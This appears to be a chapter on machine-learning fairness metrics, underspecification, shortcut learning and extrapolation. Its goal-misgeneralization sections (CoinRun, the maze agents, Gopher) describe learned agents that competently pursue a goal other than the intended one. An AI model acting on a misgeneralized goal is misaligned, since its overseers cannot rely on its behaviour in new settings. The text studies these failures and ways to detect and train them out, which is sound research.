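ProPublica and Northpointe both described the data correctly but relied on different measures. ProPublica used the false-positive and false-negative rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have had a medium or high score. Northpointe used the positive predictive value, which was similar for both groups, so a medium or high score indicated about the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and White defendants.

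Chouldechova showed that the two findings go together. If p is the base rate, then in any group

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

An invented example shows why. A score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and the score flags 70% of them, or 350. Because these 350 are 60% of everyone flagged, the score also flags about 233 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false-positive rate of 0.47. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The score flags 210 of them and, by the same reasoning, 140 of the 700 who do not reoffend, a false-positive rate of 0.20.

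This gap can appear even when no one treats the groups differently. When base rates differ, a score that produces any false positives cannot have the same positive predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate in both groups. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but it cannot make all three measures equal across groups unless it eliminates false positives.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the dataset raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the PPV but has little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, each of which is calculated only among people with the same outcome, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The labels are a more serious problem for both sides, because all the figures in the table are based on arrests. If the police catch reoffenders at different rates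 in the two groups, the table could mislead about both kinds of fairness.

### Which error matters

Since these measures conflict, an instruction to make a model "fair" or "unbiased" is incomplete. Whoever specifies the intent has to say which error matters most, and for whom, before anyone can test whether the model meets it.

The harm from a model's errors depends on what happens to the people it flags. Chouldechova considers a policy under which defendants with high scores get the longest permitted sentence and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between two groups is then the difference between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the difference in the groups' false-positive rates. If the longest and shortest sentences differ by a year, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who would not have reoffended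 serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not have. False positives are a serious harm in sentencing, but in a care programme, where a high score brings extra help, missing someone who needs it is the worse error.

Equalising one error rate across groups usually makes something else worse. Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders to bring the false-positive rate for Black defendants down to that for White defendants while keeping the PPV equal. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the PPV differ, for instance by setting a separate cutoff for each group. But two people with the same score could then get different decisions because of their race, which resembles disparate treatment. Someone who cares most about public safety may reject both options, since some estimates put the cost of a missed reoffender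 at 2.6 to 15 times that of a false alarm.

British police faced a similar choice over the software that searches for faces among about 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested it with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images, balanced by sex and across Asian, Black and White people. When a volunteer was in the database, the right photograph came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The problem was with people who were not in the database. The software should return nobody for them, but it reports a match whenever a photograph's similarity score is above a set threshold.

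At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false matches and still found 91.9% of the people who were in the database. At 0.8, it returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. The risk from a false match falls mainly on people in the database who resemble the person in the photograph.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that produced possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. Those percentages include both correct and incorrect matches, so they do not show how many real suspects the higher threshold missed. The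 police either did not have that number when they decided or did not publish it.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) points out that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match, and that the government has bought a replacement that can run without significant differences between groups. The tested software was an old version, and its maker told Biometric Update that later versions have much less bias. However, the Federation of American Scientists warns that face recognition is often more accurate than the people checking it and tends to fail on hard cases, where they may be unable to correct it.

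### The comparison with human decision-makers

Defenders of learned rules argue that the people they replace may make worse decisions. Chouldechova gives this some support, citing a large literature in which statistical risk scores tend to be more accurate than professional judgment, although the COMPAS table shows that errors can differ greatly even when accuracy is similar. A better argument for learned rules is that a model is easier to examine than a person.

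Bias is easier to measure and correct in a program than in a person. Buolamwini and Gebru could test three programs on the same 1,270 photographs and count the errors, and the companies could then change the programs, whereas nobody can test a loan officer on 20,000 applications and then correct the officer's judgment in the same way.

*Fairness and Machine Learning*, in its chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, rejects comparing a model with an individual human decision-maker. Lenders, employers and universities rarely leave important decisions to one person's judgment. They use rules, require reasons and allow appeals because people are biased and their reasoning is hard to discern. A fair comparison would be between the model and that whole process.

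The simpler comparison omits scale. A prejudiced loan officer harms only the applicants they handle, and a colleague may decide differently, but a model that a bank uses in every branch repeats the same mistake everywhere. Schwartz and colleagues list the scale and speed of possible damage among the reasons why bias in these systems needs concerted effort.

It also omits the right to contest a decision. An applicant can tell a loan officer that a credit file contains an error, but an automated process may offer no way to do so. The chapter describes a system that assessed whether sick people qualified for a state-funded carer. One of its questions was whether the person had any foot problems, and an assessor entered "no" for someone whose foot had been amputated. Someone with the authority to hear the objection and change the result would have helped that person more than a lower error rate.

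## Different rules that fit the same data

A model can have a sensible target, accurate labels and plenty of cases from every group, and still learn the wrong rule. Suppose a developer is training a program to recognise cows. Every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and the photographs without cows show no grass. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the grass both label every photograph correctly. Both also score 100% on held-out photographs from the same source, whether there are 20 or 20,000, because the cows stand on grass there too, so the test cannot show which rule the program learned.

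More than two rules fit. Two yes-or-no features, cow and grass, have four possible combinations. The data contain only photographs with both, labeled "yes", and photographs with neither, labeled "no". A rule can give either answer for a cow without grass and for grass without a cow, so four rules fit perfectly: "cow", "grass", "cow and grass", and "cow or grass". If m combinations are missing from the data, 2^m rules fit. Ten such features have 1,024 combinations, and a dataset that covered all but 24 of them would still leave about 16.8 million rules that fit.

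*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that this problem occurs in real systems. An image-labelling system labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) suggests that cows by the sea were probably rare in the training data.

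A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that makes it prefer one of the rules that fit the data. The rule that copies the outcome of the closest past borrower assumes that people with similar finances behave alike. The lender's three-number formula can only express a risk that rises or falls steadily with income. Every learner needs a preference of this kind because the data don't determine the outcome for combinations they don't contain.

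Nobody specifies a neural network's inductive bias in full. It depends on the network's design and on how training adjusts its numbers, so researchers have to discover it by experiment, and the results can change with the details. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent (a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward) to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape tended to matter more than colour.

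### Retraining with a different seed

Chance also affects which rule a network learns. Training starts from random values and takes the examples in a random order, and both depend on the seed, a number that starts the random-number generator. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used this randomness to show how much the data had left the choice of rule open. They call the procedure for training and validating a model a pipeline, and they call a pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models with equally strong held-out scores.

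They trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and checked that the held-out scores were nearly equal. They then ran stress tests, each probing a particular property that the ordinary test does not cover. A stress test may score one slice of the cases separately, draw cases from a shifted distribution, or alter one detail of a case to see whether the decision changes when it should not.

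The researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of such photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A developer who chose a copy by its score on ordinary photographs would have left its accuracy on pixelated ones almost to chance.

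Medical models showed the same pattern. Models that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina differed more from seed to seed on a type of camera absent from the training data than on familiar cameras. Models that predict acute kidney injury from health records differed in how strongly their predictions depended on the time of day and on which laboratory tests doctors had ordered. The time of day and the choice of tests can both reflect a hospital's routine as well as the state of a patient's kidneys.

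D'Amour and colleagues show that the problem also occurs in a simple epidemic model, without a neural network. In the model, each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days, so early cases grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D. Two invented diseases, one with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and the other with β = 0.6 and D = 2.5, both grow at 0.2 per day, so the first weeks of data fit either. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 6% at the peak of the second. More case counts from those weeks would only make the estimate of the growth rate more precise. A doctor's estimate of how long patients stay infectious would distinguish the two diseases.

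In an underspecified pipeline, a better rule gets the same test score as a worse one, so the developer cannot use the score to choose between them. This differs from a conflict between the test score and the right rule, where choosing by score favours the wrong rule. For example, if some of the cow photographs are blurry, grass helps to identify cows that are hard to see, so a model that uses grass will score higher than one that does not.

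Language models vary in this way too, at least when developers fine-tune them (train an existing model further on a smaller dataset). *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) found that the seed significantly changed overall scores and individual predictions. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending only on the seed. Training from scratch may give more consistent results. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 such runs and found mostly consistent behaviour with a few outliers, but its largest model had only 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

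### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the makers want the model to use. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models to find out what they relied on.

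The first dataset followed the design of the earlier work. It combined 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single US hospital with 408 X-rays with it from scientific publications and websites, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis. The second dataset seemed safer because its 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive X-rays all came from one region of Spain. Models trained on the first dataset did well on held-out X-rays from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Models trained on the Spanish dataset also did well on X-rays from that dataset and badly on those from the first.

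The researchers considered other explanations for the gap. Simpler models did no better on new hospitals. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so patients whose lungs looked normal did not cause it.

DeGrave and colleagues then altered individual images. X-rays carry a small marker that identifies the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. When they swapped the markers of one positive and one negative X-ray, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they usually appeared in positive ones, raised the predicted odds by a factor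 of about 700.

The models probably also learned some real signs of disease, but DeGrave and colleagues conclude that these account for only a minority of the models' performance. Few patients are likely to have been harmed by the models. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his university's computer science school, that such models were rarely, if ever, used clinically, because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

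### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent that has learned the wrong rule can act on it competently. CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

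This is called goal misgeneralization. In a new setting, the agent keeps its abilities but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. If the agent had fallen into the first pit, its abilities would have failed instead. A capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can bring about bad outcomes that the incompetent agent would never reach.

The "goal" here is a description of behaviour, and other descriptions may fit. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level, although further experiments favoured "move right". The coin also had some influence on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent that could not see the coin would have.

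One way to distinguish this fault from a wrongly stated target is to apply the training score to the bad behaviour. In CoinRun, running past the coin earns no reward, so the score was correct and the agent learned the wrong rule from the training levels. The health-care algorithm that predicted cost scored well while passing over sick patients, so its target was wrong. A better label helped the health programme, but CoinRun already had the right reward and needed different training levels.

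Language models can show the same fault. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test in which Gopher, a DeepMind language model, evaluated expressions with unknown variables. Gopher could ask for the missing values, but it also asked a redundant question when there were no variables. A needless question does little harm. In a long task, however, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that even a small difference between the intended and the learned goal can affect many later actions before anyone detects it.

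### Testing for the wrong rule

Stress tests work only if someone has thought of the right difference to test. Medical researchers often test a model at another hospital, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that a shortcut may work there too. Suppose men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both hospitals. A model could then predict COVID-19 better than chance at both by inferring each patient's sex from the X-ray, without detecting the disease. The researchers found that networks can identify sex from X-rays at new hospitals, so they recommend also examining which parts of an image affect the model's output.

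Developers can also test a dataset for shortcuts before training their own model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each respond to one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a model can separate positive from negative cases better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. These models detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available dataset built by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes these tests may still contain shortcuts that no one has built a model to detect.

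Disagreement between models retrained with different seeds, which can also be used to measure extrapolation, doesn't reveal a shortcut if the inductive bias leads all of them to it. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) found this kind of agreement among eight language models. In MNLI, one of its benchmarks, models judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, but the wording of the second sentence alone is often enough to predict the answer. All eight models showed the same shortcut pattern on items they had not seen before.

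High confidence does not guarantee that a model is correct. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that misleading associations in training text cause language models to make confident, consistent errors. Standard methods for detecting false statements miss these errors, which persist in larger models.

A more targeted test alters a question so that the intended rule and the suspected shortcut give different answers. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* to test whether language models link a question's grammatical pattern to its subject area. One model answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar pattern but no meaning.

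To measure the effect, the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of the model OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples in which each subject area had its own sentence patterns. The models correctly completed 92% to 94% of the facts in the familiar pattern, but only 40% to 51% of the same facts in another subject's pattern. Accuracy dropped most for the largest model. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, did not remove the problem.

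Shaib and colleagues had planted that link themselves, so those figures show that models can learn it but not how often they do. They also tested models as released. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing the pattern lowered OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 61% to 46%, but Llama-4-Maverick's only from 84% to 81%.

### Training on cases that separate the rules

Once developers know of a shortcut, they can add cases in which it gives the wrong answer. In the toy example, a photograph of a cow on a beach rules out "grass" and "cow and grass", and one of an empty meadow rules out "cow or grass". Only the intended rule fits both photographs. Real training needs more than two such cases, because it lowers the average loss and usually stops before the model fits every case perfectly.

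Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the coin's position varied only within the rightmost 20% of each training level. The agent learned to cope with coins placed anywhere in the level.

Other tasks need more examples that separate the two rules. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games and controlled the share of levels where the intended goal and a substitute required different behaviour. In one game, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, so agents could learn "go to the corner" instead of "go to the cheese". Under ordinary training, agents in two of the games pursued the substitute unless at least about 10% of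 levels separated the goals. In the third, about 1% was enough.

Training may not correct a wrong goal if the cases that distinguish it from the intended one are rare. If success earns a reward of 1 and the two goals call for different behavior on only 1% of levels, pursuing the wrong goal lowers the average reward by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average may therefore leave the wrong goal in place.

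Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried training methods that select levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent obtains. An agent that goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so training repeats those levels until the agent learns to go to the cheese. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every version of this method worked when the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of levels. In a more complex game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it used the best result seen so far as its estimate of the best possible reward, and this estimate was often too low.

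The remedy assumes that developers can find or generate the separating cases and reward the right behaviour in them. If every case available before deployment fits both goals, training cannot distinguish between them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when two goals call for the same best behaviour in every training environment, training may return a capable agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The proof does not show that this always happens. *CoinRun* (2023) instead lets an agent continue learning in the changed levels without any reward information. That assumes developers can obtain cases from the new setting, even if they cannot label them.

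Corrective data may also come too late to undo what a model learned earlier. When Brown and Young trained agents in small mazes on one goal and then another, preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. Developers also train language models in stages, but the maze results may not apply to them.

### Invariance and causal knowledge

Invariance methods are meant to find the intended rule without anyone naming the shortcut. They use data from several domains, such as farms or hospitals, and favour features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. If nearly all cows stand on grass at one farm and only half do at another, the link between grass and cows changes, while the link between a cow's shape and the label does not. These methods assume that the shortcut varies between the training domains and that the intended relation holds in new ones. If every farm is grassy,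 they cannot distinguish a rule based on grass from one based on shape.

Ordinary training on pooled data can select a rule that fails in many domains, which is a good reason to want an alternative. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a rule that errs on 30% of cases in every domain with one that makes no errors in half the domains and errs on 50% of cases in the rest. Ordinary training selects the second rule because its average error is only 25%, even though its yes-or-no decisions are no better than random guesses in half the domains.

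Invariance methods have had little success. *SWAD* (2021) compares many methods on wildlife photographs from cameras at locations absent from training. Models trained the ordinary way classified 46.1% of the photographs correctly. Invariant risk minimisation, the best-known invariance method, reached 47.6%, and a method that concentrates on the group where the model does worst reached 43.2%. Results for ordinary training at a single location varied by as much as 4.4 points either way, so the 1.5-point gain is weak evidence that invariant risk minimisation helps.

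More recent papers report similar results. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) collects several findings that pooled training is hard to beat, including a 2025 result in which better-tuned pooled training outperformed all the recent specialised methods on a standard benchmark. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) attributes the specialised methods' poor record to theories that assume many or very diverse training domains, when real projects have only a few. It finds more promise in methods that combine many versions of a model.

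Causal knowledge can rule out features that the data alone cannot. A radiologist knows that the lettering on an X-ray does not cause disease, so developers can crop it out or collect positive and negative cases in the same way. This assumes the experts are right and the records include the relevant details, such as which machine took each image. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding data does not necessarily reduce shortcut learning in medical imaging, but that more accurately annotated and less biased data can.

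Teaching language models to reason about causes has proved harder to evaluate. Fine-tuning on artificial causal problems greatly raises their scores, but *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) warns that the gains may come from shortcuts in the problems. Another approach is to train a separate model to score each step of an agent's reasoning instead of only the final answer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where a grader can check each step on its own. That evidence does not show that such scoring would detect an agent whose steps are sound but whose goal is wrong.

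## What interpolation and extrapolation mean

Rules that agree on every training case can disagree on other cases. For example, a rule that detects cows and a rule that detects grass can agree on every training photo but disagree on a photo of a cow on a beach. To predict where such disagreements will happen, developers need to define which cases fall outside the training cases. The usual distinction is that a model interpolates when it decides a case that lies among its training cases, and extrapolates when it decides a case outside them. The meaning of "among" is clear when cases have one feature, but with many features it has several definitions, which can classify the same case differently.

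### One feature

Suppose the lender's model uses only income, and the incomes in its training data run from $20,000 to $150,000. The model interpolates for an applicant who earns $75,000 and extrapolates for one who earns $400,000. It produces a probability for both, and nothing in the output shows which one is an extrapolation.

In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) fitted three kinds of model to data from a cubic curve, with a feature that ran from −2 to 2. The models behaved differently outside that range. The linear model continued in a straight line. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, gave a constant prediction because it treats an outside value like the nearest value in the training data. This can be an advantage, since it keeps predictions within the range of outcomes already observed. The neural network fitted the training data almost perfectly but behaved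 arbitrarily outside their range.

*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) argues that ordinary statistical margins of error understate the risk of extrapolating. The margins widen as predictions move away from the data, but calculating them assumes that the model still holds there. If a linear model predicts that one more year of education adds $1,000 to a person's annual income, it also predicts that 50 more years add $50,000. Somewhere between one year and 50, the prediction starts to depend more on the straight-line assumption than on the data.

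### The convex hull

With two features, checking the range of each one separately can miss cases that fall outside the training data. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) gives the example of a training set in which patients are between 25 and 60 years old, but the Hispanic patients are all between 30 and 40. A Hispanic patient aged 50 is within the overall age range and belongs to an ethnicity in the data, but the combination is absent from the training set.

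The most common definition deals with this by using the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training case. On a graph of two features, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. In general, the hull of the training cases x₁, …, x_N consists of all their weighted averages:

x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1.

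Under this definition, a model interpolates if the new case is inside the hull or on its edge. Suppose the lender has only three past borrowers, whose incomes and debts in thousands of dollars are (20, 0), (100, 0) and (100, 80). An applicant at (80, 20) is inside the hull, because the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give exactly that income and debt. An applicant at (40, 60) is outside the hull, even though both values are within the borrowers' ranges, because the only weights that sum to 1 and give (40, 60) are 0.75, −0.5 and 0.75, and one of these is negative.

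For a long time the definition was hard to use with more than a few features. The hull of n cases with k features can have on the order of n^(k/2) faces, or 10^15 for 1,000 cases and ten features. King and Zeng avoided listing the faces by checking only whether suitable weights exist. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that a computer can solve in seconds. Yousefzadeh and Cao instead compute the point in the hull closest to the new case, which also shows how far outside the hull the case is and in which features.

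King and Zeng applied their test to a large body of political science research on the effects of democracy. The data described countries year by year, with features such as trade, infant mortality and type of government. They changed only the type of government and checked whether the imagined country was still inside the hull. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside. Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was outside, because the data had no autocracy similar enough to Canada in other respects. After they changed 4,039 records of autocracies to full democracies, only 17.6% were inside the hull, compared with 53.1% of the 1,775 records they changed from democracy to autocracy.

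Cases outside the hull are also common in real datasets. Yousefzadeh and Cao found that 52% of the test cases in a census dataset on income, and 54% in a credit dataset from FICO, were outside the hull of the training cases. In a set of veterans' health records with 23 features, about 15% of test cases were outside, even with 838,860 training cases.

### Fitting the training data exactly

Neural network researchers also use "interpolate" in an unrelated sense, to mean fitting every training case exactly. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes an "interpolation threshold", the size at which a model first makes no errors on its training data. As a network gets larger, its error on new cases often falls, rises near this threshold and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

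This sense describes a model, whereas the geometric sense describes a case. The rule that copies the outcome of the closest past borrower fits its training data exactly, so it interpolates in this sense even when the lender applies it to someone with ten times the income of any past borrower. The three-number formula makes errors on its training data, but applying it to a new case can still be interpolation in the geometric sense.

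### Why new images fall outside the hull

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that when data have more than about 100 dimensions, a new case almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each case has 100 independent features, all with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A new case will lie about √100 = 10 units from the centre. Measured along the line from the centre through the new case, the positions of the training cases also have a standard normal distribution, so the furthest of a million training cases will reach only about 5. A weighted average cannot lie further along the line than the furthest case in it, so the new case, at 10, is outside the hull. The new case is not unusual, because the training cases are also about 10 units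 from the centre, but in other directions.

Balestriero and colleagues rely on a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. If the number of training cases is below

2^(d/2) / d,

the chance that a new case lies inside their hull approaches zero as d grows. For d = 100, the formula gives 2^50/100, or about 10^13 cases. Each further ten dimensions multiply the requirement by about 30.

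Real data are not spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition. They described each photograph by its embedding, or learned representation, which is a list of 512 numbers that a trained network computes from it. Using a random subset of these numbers, they checked how many of 100,000 test photographs were inside the hull of a million training photographs.

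| Numbers used from the embedding | Test photographs inside the hull |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 26% |
| 30 | 1% |

Using more of the 512 numbers could lower the share of cases inside the hull further but could not raise it, because a case inside the hull for all the features is also inside it for any subset of them.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models, including those that outperform people, extrapolate almost all the time. Whether a photograph is inside the hull therefore poorly predicts whether a model will classify it correctly. The researchers call for better geometric definitions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) had already pointed out that a model may have to extrapolate in this sense even when its training and test cases come from the same source.

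The argument is weaker for tables with few features, where some cases still fall inside the hull and others outside. Nearly half of the people in Yousefzadeh and Cao's income dataset were inside the hull. The dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat space containing the data, which can be lower than the number of recorded features. If 100 features are weighted sums of the same four quantities, the hull has only four dimensions, and far fewer cases are enough to fill it.

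### Replies to the argument

One reply, which Freeborn takes from the AI researcher François Chollet, is that natural data lie near curved surfaces of much lower dimension than the space around them. Photographs of a face as it turns from left to right each contain thousands of pixels, but the angle alone determines each one, so the photographs lie along a curve. The photograph at 40 degrees is between those at 30 and 50 on this curve, but not on the straight line between them, whose midpoint is a double exposure of the two. A network that has learned the curve could interpolate along it.

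Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated Chollet's reply. They simulated data along a one-dimensional curve that bent through many dimensions, and the number of cases needed to keep new ones inside the hull still grew exponentially. Anyone who gives this reply therefore has to concede that new images are outside the hull and argue that the hull is the wrong region to consider. They also give up a definition that anyone can check, because nobody knows the exact surface on which photographs lie. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, because most predictions are extrapolation with respect to the hull but close to interpolation on the surface, and networks probably extrapolate poorly beyond the surface.

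Other critics object that a case inside the hull may still be unlike any training case. King and Zeng acknowledge that most of the data can lie near the edge of the hull, with a void in the middle. Yousefzadeh and Cao note that the hull of a dataset on occupations includes someone who is 20% nurse, 50% farmer and 30% programmer. This objection is consistent with everything that Balestriero and colleagues say about cases outside the hull, and it is another reason to look for a better definition.

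Density may be a better basis for the definition than the convex hull. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) describes interpolation as prediction in regions with enough training data. For images, density has to be measured in a suitable space, because moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes nearly every pixel but leaves the content the same. *Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) reports that two images can be close together in pixels but far apart in a network's learned features, or the reverse. Test images were still outside the hull of the training data in the 64-dimensional learned space examined in that paper, so this reply also accepts that they are outside the hull and relies on closeness instead.

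It also makes the definition depend on what the network has learned. A network that recognises cows by the grass may place an empty meadow close to its training photographs of cows. The meadow would then count as a familiar case, although the network's answer is wrong.

### Support and distance

Extrapolation can also mean deciding a case outside the support of the training distribution. A case is in the support if the distribution gives positive probability to cases within any distance of it, however small. By this definition, a model interpolates on every test photograph that comes from the same source as the training photographs, even though nearly all of them are outside the hull.

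King and Zeng considered this definition but preferred the hull, because the support is difficult or impossible to estimate from a sample with more than a few features. The support also doesn't distinguish rare cases from common ones. A record-breaking heatwave may come from the same distribution as ordinary weather but lie far from every day in the training data. Engelke and colleagues treat such cases as extrapolation. They point out that regions without data contain no information, so any guarantee there needs an added assumption. They assume that the probabilities of extreme values follow one of a few standard mathematical patterns, which they estimate from the largest values in the data.

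Distance gives a matter of degree instead of a yes or no. The distance from a new case x to the training data is the smallest of its distances to the individual training cases:

D(x) = min over i of ‖x − x_i‖.

Anyone using this formula must choose the units. King and Zeng divide the difference in each feature by that feature's range in the data and average the results, so a distance of 0.1 means an average difference of a tenth of the range. Yousefzadeh and Cao used raw units. One veteran in their data was 189 units from the closest point in the hull, and his platelet count alone accounted for about 42% of the squared distance. His creatinine, a measure of how well the kidneys work, was 10.9, compared with 1.1 at the closest point. That difference accounted for less than 1% of the squared distance, though a doctor would probably notice it first.

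### How far models can disagree

Shen and Meinshausen propose a measure that depends on the models as well as the data, which they call extrapolation uncertainty. First choose a class of models. Then take any two models in the class that agree everywhere on the training support, and find the largest disagreement that any such pair can have at a distance of up to δ from it:

Two functions f and g that agree everywhere on the training support may still differ outside it. U(δ) is the largest possible difference |f(x) − g(x)| between two such functions at any point x within distance δ of the support.

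Suppose the lender's data cover all incomes up to $150,000, and an applicant earns $170,000. If the lender considers only straight lines, two models that agree up to $150,000 agree everywhere, and the uncertainty is zero. If the lender allows any curve whose predicted risk changes by at most half a percentage point per $1,000, one model could rise by 10 points over the extra $20,000 while another falls by 10, so the uncertainty is 20 points. If the lender allows any continuous curve, the only limit is that a probability must lie between 0% and 100%.

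King and Zeng proved an early version of this result. If two models agree at some point in the data, and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂ respectively, then at a distance D from that point they can differ by at most (L₁ + L₂) × D. This bound grows with distance for any such pair of models, but it is only an upper limit, so two particular models may still agree far beyond the data.

Retraining a model with different seeds, as D'Amour and colleagues did, gives a rough idea of this disagreement. Retraining samples only the models that one training procedure tends to find, so models across the whole class may disagree more.

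The measure's weakness is that a narrow class produces low uncertainty by assumption. If the class contains only straight lines, the uncertainty is zero even when the true relation is a cubic curve. King and Zeng had a similar dispute with critics who preferred measures that assume a particular form for the relation. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), they granted that measures based only on the data may be too cautious if such assumptions are correct, but replied that researchers are usually unsure of the assumptions.

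Shen and Meinshausen look for an assumption less restrictive than a straight line. Most statistical models add random variation to the outcome, as in Y = g(X) + noise. They instead add it to the feature, as in Y = g(X + noise). Suppose a lender records income at application, but repayment depends on what the borrower earns over the following year. Some borrowers recorded at $150,000 will earn $160,000, so the spread of outcomes among people at the edge of the data contains information about incomes just beyond it. Shen and Meinshausen prove that a model fitted to this whole spread can extrapolate if g always rises or always falls, whereas one fitted only to the average outcome cannot. If the variation is in the outcome instead, the data contain no such information.

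*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the measure to text. The training support is the set of word sequences in a model's training data, and the distance between two sequences can be the number of positions at which they differ. Disagreement between two models is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of possible next words. The uncertainty is zero at δ = 0 and never falls as δ grows, because a larger δ includes more prompts. Since users' prompts almost never match a training sequence exactly, language models nearly always extrapolate in this sense.

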